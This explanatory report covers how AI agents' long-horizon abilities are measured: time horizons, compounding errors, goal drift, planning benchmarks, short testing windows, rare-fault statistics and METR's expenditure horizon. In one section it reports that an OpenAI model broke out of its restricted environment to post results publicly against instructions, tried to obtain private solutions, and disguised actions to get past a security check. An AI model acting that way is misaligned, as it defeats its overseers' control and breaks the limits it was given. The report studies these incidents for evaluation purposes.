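MirrorCode also allows much larger budgets per run than usual. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that existing software benchmarks often cap spending at $1 to $10 per task, even when the work would take a person weeks. A single run on one of MirrorCode's largest tasks cost $2,600.

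Agents did well on some very large programs. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes the same job would take an engineer without AI two to 17 weeks. The benchmark's public leaderboard uses 15 medium and large programs, each in two programming languages. Opus 4.7 led it with 56%, but every model failed the most complex tasks.

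Results like gotree are good evidence that an agent can have a 12-hour horizon and still complete longer tasks. The METR staff member who counted the 19 tasks makes a similar point about projects in which agents wrote a web browser or a C compiler. The agents' work was imperfect, but better than a naive reading of their horizons would have suggested.

MirrorCode still didn't fill the gap in METR's suite. METR's staff found MirrorCode's tasks less representative of the work the suite already covered than they had hoped. An agent rebuilding gotree, for example, has an unusually exact target that doesn't change halfway through. If METR had added these programs to its suite, horizons might have jumped because the new tasks were a different kind of work. Agents had also begun to solve many of the tasks before the developers finished building the benchmark.

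The original programs are open source, so models have probably seen much of the code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found no sign of it for several programs that agents rebuilt, but did find signs of it for some that they failed to rebuild. Memorisation therefore can't explain all the successes, though it may still have inflated the scores.

The estimates of how long people would take are another weakness. The estimate for gotree is two to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 hours. This more than eightfold range is too wide to fix a point on METR's curve. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the hardest programs would take people weeks to months.

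### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in a post whose title indicates that the difficulty remains, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks with estimated lengths far beyond those of the original suite, along with more open-ended ones that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

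The extra tasks seem to have raised the limit on how long a task the tests can measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or some 40 hours. METR's earlier measurements became unreliable at 16 hours.

The reliability of the new figure depends on how the task lengths were determined. METR's post has an appendix on "Difficulty Estimation and Baselining", which suggests that METR used estimates as well as timed human attempts. The longest tasks are the most likely to rely on estimates, because a 160-hour attempt is expensive. If the new estimates are as rough as METR's earlier ones, which could be off by a factor of four, a task listed at 40 hours could take anywhere from 10 to 160 hours.

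If these errors are random, they partly cancel out across many tasks, but a bias shared by the estimators doesn't. For example, they might all forget how much faster people get in the third week of a project. Evaluators would normally catch such a bias by comparing estimates with timed attempts, but very few timed attempts exist for tasks this long.

Any suite also needs a good supply of tasks that the best agents fail. To measure a horizon of 40 hours, it needs many tasks of 80 hours, 160 hours and more. Faisal gives the current doubling time as about 3.6 months, which would take the horizon to 160 hours by the summer of 2027. METR would then want tasks of at least 320 hours. A person working full time would need two months to finish one, and by then the agents' horizon would have risen by nearly half. METR is therefore looking at ways to set task lengths without timing people, such as training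 AI judges to estimate difficulty.

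## Why a failed long run does not show that the plan was bad

An agent that has no money at the end of its simulated year in the shop may have planned badly or failed for another reason, and its balance doesn't show which.

| Cause of failure | What the agent did in the shop |
|---|---|
| Poor plan | Spent its cash on winter coats in March |
| Slip in execution | Meant to order 100 coats and ordered 1,000 |
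| Lost memory | Repeated an order it had placed the week before |
| Missing knowledge | Relied on a supplier that closes every August |
| Changed goal | Started giving away stock to win good reviews |

These causes overlap. A careful planner would have checked large orders before sending them and asked the supplier about holidays, so some slips and gaps in knowledge are partly failures of planning too. But an owner who wants a better agent still needs to know which cause contributed most to the failure, because a better memory won't help an agent that buys winter coats in March.

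### How small errors accumulate

If each step of a run succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the agent never repairs a mistake, a run of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. Setting this to one half gives the number of steps at which the agent succeeds half the time:

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

| Success rate per step | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
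|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 90% |

The Tower of Hanoi with ten discs takes 1,023 moves, and a simple rule gives the right move every time. An agent that knows the rule but gets one move in a thousand wrong would solve the puzzle in 36% of attempts. If it got one move in a hundred wrong, it would solve the puzzle about once in 29,000 attempts. An evaluator who saw only the failures might well conclude that the agent couldn't plan.

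Sinha, Arun and colleagues point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that small gains in accuracy on each step can produce very large gains in a model's horizon, the length of task it completes. Raising that accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show up in a test of single steps, but it makes the horizon ten times longer. An agent's horizon could therefore grow a great deal without any improvement in its plans.

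The formula underestimates the success rate of agents that notice and repair their mistakes. If an agent repairs nine out of ten slips, a 99% success rate per step is effectively 99.9%. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by an early GPT-4 agent and 32 by a newer one, and found that the newer agent was much better at adapting to a mistake instead of repeating the failed action.

### A constant rate of failure

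Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, applied the same reasoning to METR's time horizons. In the model that Ord (2025) sets out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the time a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample, and its 50% time horizon *h* is a half-life:

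*S*(*t*) = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

Here *S*(*t*) is the chance of success at a task of length *t*. To find the 80% horizon, set *S*(*t*) to 0.8 and take logarithms:

*t*₈₀ = *h* × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.322 *h*

By the same calculation, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is how Ord explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice.

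The model has only one parameter per agent, and Ord found that it fitted METR's original data roughly as well as METR's own two-parameter curve. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. He claimed only that the failure rate was roughly constant.

METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at 15. Given that 50% horizon, Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and Ord considered the difference within the margin of error. Other AI models fit less well. Ord's model predicts that the 50% horizon will be about three times the 80% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues report ratios of four to six, and for Claude Opus 4.5 the ratio was nearly eleven. These agents fail more often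 on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than a constant rate would imply. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Ord, because METR reads its 80% horizons off a fitted curve that a few careless failures on easy tasks can flatten.

Ord has since changed his mind. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, he concluded in 2026 that an agent's risk of failure probably declines as the task goes on. If so, a shop owner's agent that had lasted until June would be less likely to fail in July than it was in January.

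The same curve can appear when the risk is constant within each task. Suppose half the tasks in a suite have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of ten hours. As task length increases from zero to one hour, the average success rate drops by 28%. From eight hours to nine, it drops by only 7% of its eight-hour value, because the agent was already failing nearly all the harder tasks at eight hours. The risk seems to have fallen by three quarters, even though it is constant within every task. Ord noted this possibility in a footnote to his original paper and also raised it as one explanation of the human results, which decline more slowly than a constant rate predicts. People succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours, when the constant-rate model would give 6%. They may be better than agents at correcting mistakes,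 or the average may mix people of different ability.

Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If the risk of failure is constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as a single run of a two-hour task does, provided the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at both lengths. If both runs succeed more often than that, the risk may be rising as the work proceeds. *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, a reanalysis of METR's original data, reports this pattern for all five of the frontier models examined. With the enlarged suite, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. A loose link between human time and difficulty could also produce the pattern, so METR's data don't settle whether an agent's risk rises, falls or stays the same during a long task.

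A more direct approach is to make the same kind of task longer and measure how the success rate changes. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of 10,664 runs, did this for 36 combinations of model and task. A constant success rate per step gave the best fit in 28 of them. In the other eight, success followed a threshold, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to some length and then failing. How fast success declined depended almost as much on the kind of task as on the model. The study tested only two alternatives to a constant rate, a threshold and a straight line, so the 28 cases show that *p*ⁿ is a decent approximation, but a slowly changing error rate might fit some of them better.

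### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested how well models carry out a plan they have been given. They gave each model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn they named one or more words, and the model had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total. The words served as the plan and the dictionary as the knowledge, so any error had to come from execution.

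With one word per turn and no written reasoning, all but the two smallest models in the main experiment got the first turn right every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would give a similar result, but Qwen3-32B's accuracy started at 100% and fell.

The decline could have happened because the growing history made each turn harder, or because errors in that history encouraged new ones. Sinha and colleagues tested this by setting the proportion of wrong answers in the earlier turns and measuring accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still somewhat lower than at the start, which they attribute to length alone. It fell further as they added errors. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free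 history, but they too got worse when the history contained mistakes.

One slip makes the next more likely, which breaks the independence assumption behind *p*ⁿ. A run can therefore deteriorate quickly after an unlucky start, regardless of the plan. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because most of the models' training rewarded continuing a text in the way it had been going.

Models that reason at length before answering did not become less accurate after earlier errors. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Training for correct results may have weakened the models' tendency to continue a pattern. Their earlier reasoning was also left out of the history, which may have helped by making them work through each turn afresh.

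Reasoning also increased how much a model could do in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add even two numbers without it, while R1, the reasoning model in the same family, could add about 200. GPT-5 could add more than 1,000 and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432, both with at least 80% accuracy.

Sinha and colleagues wrote partly in reply to Shojaee and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that reasoning models offer only an illusion of thinking because they eventually fail when a puzzle gets longer. Sinha and colleagues answer that the models had the right plan, because they followed it correctly for many steps before making a mistake. The running-total experiment shows that mistakes in carrying out a plan can cause such failures. It doesn't show how often they do so in real work, where the steps vary and an agent can write a short program to do the adding. The main score also gives no credit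 for correcting an earlier mistake, though such corrections may be most of what matters in running a shop.

### When the goal changes

An agent can execute every step correctly and still fail because it is working towards a goal other than the one it was given. Researchers call this goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Technical Report* by putting agents in charge of a fictional investment fund. Each agent was told either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and traded for 30 simulated quarters. During that time it received news stories and emails that favoured the other goal but didn't order it to switch. For example, an email might argue that pension funds needed better returns.

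The drift score measures how much an agent's purchases under pressure differ from those it made in a run without pressure. An agent that put 80% of its budget into suitable stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure would score 0.2, and the maximum is 1. Under a prompt that only stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more forceful prompt, which told the agent that this was its only goal, reduced drift sharply in every case.

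Drift was harder to prevent when the agents had to change course. In another experiment, they first pursued profit as a means to an end and then had to return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made a purchase that showed drift in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens of history. Across the models, the agents failed to sell the old stocks more often than they bought the wrong new ones. An evaluator would find it hard to tell from the records whether an agent that failed to sell had drifted, forgotten a step, or followed a plan that never included selling.

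When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking period with filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they replaced the agents' earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of those replies. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their own past behaviour, much as Sinha's models repeated their errors. However, most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

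Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the stock-trading test and found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model except GPT-4o mini. They then had each newer model continue a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, even though both had held to the goal when they started from scratch. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. Reasoning helped but wasn't always enough. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it.

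A similar situation would arise if a shop owner replaced a weak agent with a stronger one in July and kept the records from the first six months. If the shop then failed, testing the new agent from a clean start might reveal nothing wrong.

Some apparent drift comes from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini followed its goal perfectly only after Menon and colleagues stated that the budget it had to use included the stocks it already held. Results also changed a good deal when the researchers moved from the investment fund to a simulated emergency room. Both sets of experiments use two opposed goals, which makes drift easy to measure, but most jobs are not structured this way. An agent running a shop has to balance profit, reviews and cash in hand, and a shift in that balance could be drift or a sensible response to a bad month.

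### Tests built to isolate planning

Researchers have also tried to test the plan separately from the rest of the job. The simplest way is to give the model a classical planning problem, which specifies the starting position, the permitted moves and the goal. A program can then check whether the model's list of moves reaches the goal. PlanBench (Valmeekam and colleagues, 2023) is an early benchmark of this kind for language models. *DEEPPLANNING* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models struggled to plan reliably in such tests, but the problems did not require them to find information.

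If a model fails a fully specified puzzle, the cause can't be missing knowledge or outside pressure to change the goal, but it could still be a slip in carrying out the plan. A model that has to write out 1,023 moves is executing a plan as well as making one, and a single wrong move can invalidate the list. Short puzzles reduce this problem but test only short plans.

DeepPlanning also requires the agent to search for information. It has 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks. To plan a trip, the agent must query databases of trains, flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions, and produce a schedule accurate to the minute with a full budget. It discovers some obstacles only while searching, such as a museum that is closed on the chosen day. For shopping, it must find the right products and combine coupons to get the lowest total price. The agent never takes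 the trip or receives the goods, so nothing can go wrong after the plan is finished.

GPT-5.2 did best, getting an average of 44.6% of tasks completely correct. On the travel tasks, it met most of the individual requirements but got only 35.0% of the itineraries fully right. Zhang and colleagues take gaps like this as a sign that agents struggle to combine correct pieces into a coherent plan.

Accumulated error could explain that gap just as well. On average, GPT-5.2 passed each of eight feasibility checks on a trip 88.5% of the time, and it satisfied all of the traveller's personal requests 83.3% of the time. If these results were independent and the eight checks equally hard, it would get everything right 0.885⁸ × 0.833, or 31%, of the time. The same calculation gives 11% for Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 22.7%. Both models did better than independent errors would predict, so a low score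 for whole plans isn't by itself evidence that models have particular difficulty with whole plans.

Zhang and colleagues examined 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5 and found that problems with the plan as a whole, such as overlapping appointments or a missed combination of coupons, were the most common type. They counted 101 such problems in the 80 travel runs and 52 in the 60 shopping runs. But some runs also contained other errors. The agent might never look up the journey time between two sights, or it might find a price of 100 yuan and write 150 in the budget. GPT-5.2 made about 224 tool calls per travel task, which gave it many chances to lose details. DeepPlanning therefore separates planning from acting on the plan, but only partly separates it from memory and careful copying.

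*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can revise a plan when part of it stops working. It has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools. The agent can't see the full list of tools, so it has to search for them. It may also need information from one tool to use another. The shortest solutions take five to nine tool calls. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, solving 77% of the tasks.

Liu and colleagues then sabotage some of the tools while always leaving at least one working route to the answer. GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of tasks with no sabotage, about 30% when a single route remained, and 11.4% when that route was the longest one. The goal and the domain are the same in each condition, so the drop is fairly good evidence about replanning. But it also includes cases where the agent didn't notice that anything was wrong and so had no reason to replan. Tools that silently returned nonsense,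 such as "tuna" as the status of a refund, did more harm than tools that reported an error.

The benchmark also records what models do during a task, which helps to explain individual scores. GPT-5.4 Mini solved only 3% of tasks, but more than half of its tool calls were invalid, for instance because it used a tool it hadn't retrieved or supplied the wrong inputs. Its low score is therefore weak evidence about its ability to plan. Llama 3.3 70B's searches found nearly as many kinds of information as GPT-5.4's, yet it solved 19% of tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 52%, so a lack of exploration can't explain the difference. Weaker models mostly searched forwards from the information they had. The more often a model also worked backwards from the answer it needed, the better it tended to do (*r* = 0.80). That looks like a real difference in planning, though the correlation comes from only ten models.

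### Sorting failures after the run

For tasks that nobody designed to isolate planning, evaluators can read the records of failed runs and label what went wrong. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, tried to do this on a large scale with a benchmark called HORIZON. They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and made the tasks longer by adding necessary steps or joining several tasks together. A language model then read the records and assigned the failures to seven categories:

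- **Environment:** the agent misses a change or an error message.
- **Instruction:** the request is ambiguous, or the agent misreads it.
- **False assumption:** the agent acts on something it never checked.
- **Planning error:** it chooses the wrong steps or the wrong order.
- **Catastrophic forgetting:** it ignores a constraint that is still in its context.
- **Memory limitation:** the information has dropped out of its context.
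- **Accumulated error:** it builds on an earlier mistake.

These distinctions can help in choosing a fix. Suppose a shopping agent buys a refurbished phone after the customer asked for a new one. A larger memory may help if the request has dropped out of the agent's context, but not if the request was still there and the agent ignored it. Wang and colleagues conclude that planning errors and memory problems become the main causes of failure as tasks get longer, and that stronger models alone are unlikely to fix them.

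The strength of this evidence depends on how reliable the labels are. Two experts independently labelled 40 failed runs and reached a kappa of 0.61, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The language model's labels reached 0.84, but they were compared with only one expert's labels, so the model may have reproduced judgements that the other expert would dispute. Forty runs is also a small sample for seven categories, since a rare category may have appeared only a few times.

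A single run can have several labels, which Wang and colleagues consider a strength. An agent might forget a constraint, make a false assumption as a result and then spend 50 steps building on it. The labels describe these errors but don't establish which one made the run fail. To test that, an evaluator would have to correct one error, restart the agent from that point and see whether it succeeded. Sinha and colleagues did something close to this when they removed errors from a model's history. Their result is stronger evidence of a cause than a label, although it comes from a much simpler task.

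### What a fully specified puzzle leaves out

The tests that best isolate planning give the agent a problem someone has already solved. Zhang and colleagues adjust their databases until each task has exactly one best answer, and Liu and colleagues discard any task with no valid route. This makes grading reliable, but it removes a large part of long-term planning, which is deciding what to aim for when nobody knows the best answer and some of the relevant facts, such as next winter's demand for coats, don't exist yet.

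In a puzzle, gathering information takes at most a few tool calls, but a shop owner may have to stock 20 coats and lose money on some of them to learn whether customers want any. A good plan might therefore look wasteful for the first three months. Puzzles rarely reward this kind of experiment, and a grader looking for the shortest valid sequence would give it a lower score.

Puzzles also lack the delay between a decision and its effects. DeepPlanning's itineraries cover seven days, but the agent writes each one in a single session and never has to revise it in response to events earlier in the trip. PlanBench-XL does require revision, but the evidence that a tool is broken appears immediately. When a supplier becomes less reliable over six months, the evidence is much weaker because it is mixed with ordinary late deliveries.

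In a classical puzzle, a correct plan always works because chance plays no part. In a shop, a sound plan might make money in 80% of possible years and a mediocre one in 60%, so even the sound plan would fail one year in five with perfect execution. A single failed year is twice as likely under the mediocre plan, which is only weak evidence about which plan the agent followed. Evaluators would need about 80 simulated years of each plan to have a good chance of telling the two apart by their pass rates.

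## What short testing windows and fixed budgets leave out

Evaluators seldom have the time or money to simulate 80 years of running a shop. An AI company gives them a testing window, which is the calendar time they have with a model before they must report. Each attempt also has a run budget that limits tokens, time or money. In a short window, evaluators tend to miss behaviour that is rare or slow to appear. Whether an agent or a human expert seems better at the same job can depend on the run budget.

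### What fits into two weeks

A time-horizon evaluation typically takes METR at least one to two weeks, and much of that time goes to work other than watching the agent. Staff first set up access to the model and debug the connection. They try the agent on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold, and fix failures unrelated to its ability. Then they launch about 1,000 scored runs. In theory these take about a day, but the infrastructure often breaks or a task needs repair, and staff have to start again. Afterwards they search the runs for cheating, both with software and by hand, and check that the agent had enough tokens.

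For its September evaluation, METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks. One was a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested conceptual reasoning. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. These questions concern months of work by a whole company. METR called its evaluation preliminary.

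Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model concludes that Opus 5.5 is far from able to replace the company's researchers, and describes external testing as consistent with that. Five tasks could hardly support a stronger word than "consistent". METR took 11 weeks over a later investigation inside Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

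Ten business days is half the time the EU's Code of Practice treats as appropriate for most risks, but it is not unusually short. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists 2025 testing windows ranging from less than a week to three weeks.

| Model | External evaluator | Reported window |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | Most of the work in one week |
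| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days or three weeks, depending on the source |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
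| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | METR | Ten business days |

An AI model compiled most of this list, and a person spot-checked it. The list covers only evaluations with a disclosed length, but it is good enough to show that testing windows have not grown along with agents' time horizons. Evaluators still get a few weeks at most.

Sometimes the testing window is too short to reach a conclusion. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, ahead of the model's launch on 5 February. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop.

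Evaluators can save time by comparing a model with its predecessor. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated the 50% horizon at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. It judged the model low-risk partly because it was an incremental step from GPT-5, with no risk-critical changes to its architecture, training incentives or what it could access. This comparison is a sensible use of a two-week testing window, provided the new model fails in ways evaluators already know about.

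Access to a model's raw reasoning also helps evaluators, because it can show things the model's actions don't, such as whether it recognises a test. OpenAI gave METR (2026) this access for a June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How rare behaviour escapes a test

Suppose the shop's agent has a fault that makes it email the full customer list to a supplier once in every 1,000 agent-hours on average, where an agent-hour is one agent working for one hour. If the risk is the same in every hour, the chance that evaluators see no such email in *T* agent-hours is

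*P*(none) = e^(−*T*/1,000)

Suppose an agent has a fault that occurs at random, on average once per 1,000 agent-hours. If evaluators test the agent for 200 hours, for example in a thousand runs averaging 12 minutes each, the probability that they miss the fault is e^(−0.2), or about 82%. If a company then ran 30,000 copies of the agent at once, the fault would occur 30 times an hour on average, or once every two minutes.

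As with a perfect record on test tasks, a test with no incidents still puts an upper limit on the incident rate. The last column of this table gives that limit at 95% confidence.

| Agent-hours of testing | Chance of missing the fault | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 82% | Once in 67 hours |
| 1,000 | 37% | Once in 334 hours |
| 3,000 | 5% | Once in 1,000 hours |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | Once in 3,300 hours |

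An AI agent that completes 200 hours of testing without an incident could still have an average rate of one incident every 67 hours. At that rate, 30,000 agents running at once would produce an incident about every eight seconds.

Evaluators can collect 3,000 agent-hours in a day by running 125 agents at once, but these short runs can replace longer ones only if the risk is the same throughout a run. Suppose an agent is told to keep a list private and leaks it only in its third week, after the instruction has dropped out of its memory. One-day runs would not reveal this fault, however many there were, and a window of ten business days would close before any agent reached its third week.

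The test also has to contain whatever sets off the behaviour. If no supplier in the test shop ever asks for customer details, 10,000 hours may pass without a leak. The two-minute interval is only an average, and leaks may come in bursts because copies of one model share the same weaknesses. If a popular supplier starts asking every shop for its customer list, thousands of agents could send it on the same afternoon.

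### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case of problems that appeared only after the pre-deployment tests. The model was built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had announced two months earlier that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI then let some of its staff use the model under monitoring.

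The existing tests suited models that worked for shorter periods. When earlier models ran into a restriction, they stopped and returned to the user. Many usual safety controls also judge one action at a time, blocking it or asking the user to approve it.

The new model often kept trying when it met an obstacle. During an internal evaluation on the NanoGPT speedrun, OpenAI told it to post its results only on the company's Slack. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then followed the contest's instructions, which ask for a public submission. On another problem, it tried to get hold of private solutions that other systems had submitted. When a security check blocked it, it disguised part of what it was doing to get past. Each step could look acceptable on its own, but nobody would have approved the whole sequence.

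OpenAI paused access to the model and built new evaluations from the failures it had seen. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained the new model to remember them better. A new monitor reads the whole run as it develops and can pause it. OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later had seen no serious circumvention.

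OpenAI doesn't report how many hours the model worked or how often it misbehaved, so outsiders can't calculate how much testing would have caught these failures. They also can't easily judge how much reassurance to take from the later weeks without a serious incident.

A lack of time may not have been the main problem, since the model took one hour to break out of the restricted environment, which would fit into any testing window. If earlier models always gave up when blocked, evaluators had little reason to check what a model would do after that. A test that ended when the model was blocked would have missed the behaviour however often they ran it.

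Evaluations built from past incidents help with the next model only if it fails in similar ways. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that it has extended its alignment tests, which check for unwanted behaviour, to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, but that the tests still have limits. OpenAI thinks no fixed set of tests can cover everything, and recommends releasing models gradually and watching how they behave.

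Gradual release allows more hours of observation than a testing window, but the incidents it reveals have real effects. OpenAI quickly withdrew the model's public submission to the speedrun. By then other contestants had seen it, and six later record submissions cite it.

### When the budget decides the result

Evaluators also have to decide how much an agent may spend on each attempt, and the choice can change the result. On RE-Bench, a 2024 set of machine-learning research problems, agents did better than human experts on small budgets and worse on large ones, so someone who tried only one budget could have concluded either that agents were better or that they were worse. In a July note on agents' spending, METR (2026) cites this result and finds the same pattern in PaperBench, a 2025 test of reproducing research papers.

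METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. They find these quickly, so they beat a person at first, but then they run out while the person keeps finding more. Running an agent twice doesn't double the gain, because the first run has already found most of the improvements the second could find.

Agents and budgets have grown since 2024, and newer results vary considerably from task to task. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write the data used to improve other AI models. With the usual limit of 45 minutes, the model Kimi K3 scored 0.184. It could have scored low because it lacked ability or time, so the researchers raised the limit to 180 minutes.

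| Part of the benchmark | 45 minutes | 180 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.184 | 0.541 |

With more than 45 minutes, the agent's average score almost tripled, and its best subject changed from AutomationBench to Terminal-Bench-Science. The 45-minute scores would therefore have misled anyone using them to decide where the agent was weak. The extra time mainly helped it judge how difficult its material should be. The experiment covers one agent with two scored attempts at each of 24 tasks, and the two conditions differed in some other ways, but such a large increase is unlikely to be luck.

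*ReX-MLE* (2025), which tests agents on building systems for analysing medical images, raised the time limit from 24 to 72 hours on four challenges and found minimal improvement for most agents. On two of the challenges, nearly every agent stayed at the bottom of the human ranking. The researchers attributed this to a lack of specialist engineering skill. In this case the shorter limit gave about the right answer, but the longer test was needed to establish that.

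Comparing runs that happened to be long or short is much weaker evidence. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which gave nine agents open research problems drawn from 15 papers, found that agents that ran longer tended to do worse than other agents on the same paper. The association was −0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. If there were no ties, the longer run did better in about 35 of every 100 pairs. But the researchers point out that the slower agents may have been weaker. They also found no sign that a given agent did better on the papers where it ran longer, but those papers may have been harder. To find out what a budget does, evaluators have to change the budget and keep the agent and the task the same, as the *AutoDataBench* researchers largely did.

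An agent may also stop long before its budget runs out. In the two case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents could check their remaining time, tokens and computing power at any time. Both left more than half of their API budget unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the work again. In one run, the agent tried and abandoned six approaches in the first 14 hours, then never changed its approach again, although 110 hours remained before the original deadline. The researchers suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text about what people can do.

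Evaluators often deal with this by telling the agent to continue. METR's software does so in its spending tests, and according to the leaderboard of another benchmark, PostTrainBench, someone had to prompt GPT-5.5 by hand each time it stopped early. This makes sense for measuring the most an agent can achieve. But deciding what to do with the next 110 hours is part of long-term planning, and an agent that gets these reminders no longer has to decide whether to continue. A shop owner who doesn't plan to supervise the agent would want to see its results without the reminders.

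*TML-Bench* (2026) tests agents at three time limits because it treats finding a quick first solution and improving steadily as different abilities. Its longest limit is only 20 minutes, but the same design would work with limits of several days.

### METR's expenditure horizon

METR's July note turns the budget itself into the measurement. An agent's *expenditure horizon* on a problem is the amount of money at which the agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. Below it the agent is the better buy, and above it the human is. If *A*(*x*) is the agent's percentage improvement after it has spent *x* dollars, and a human needs *c* dollars for each 1%, the expenditure horizon *x*\* is the point where

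*A*(*x*\*) = *x*\* / *c*

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time on eight H100 processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 successive records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR (2026) noted in April that the contest credited four recent records to AI agents.

To estimate the cost of the human work, METR interviewed two leading contestants about six of their records. These had taken about 140 hours and improved the time by 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. Most of those hours went into ideas that failed. METR also had an AI model estimate the work behind every record, and raised the model's estimates because they were lower than the contestants' own. It settled on about 16 hours for each 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

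Six models then each made one long run, starting from a record set in March 2026. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days and use 32 processors at once. Training times vary by chance, so METR later re-ran each claimed improvement more than 40 times. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, leaving them with expenditure horizons of zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 made the largest final improvement, about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 reached about 1%.

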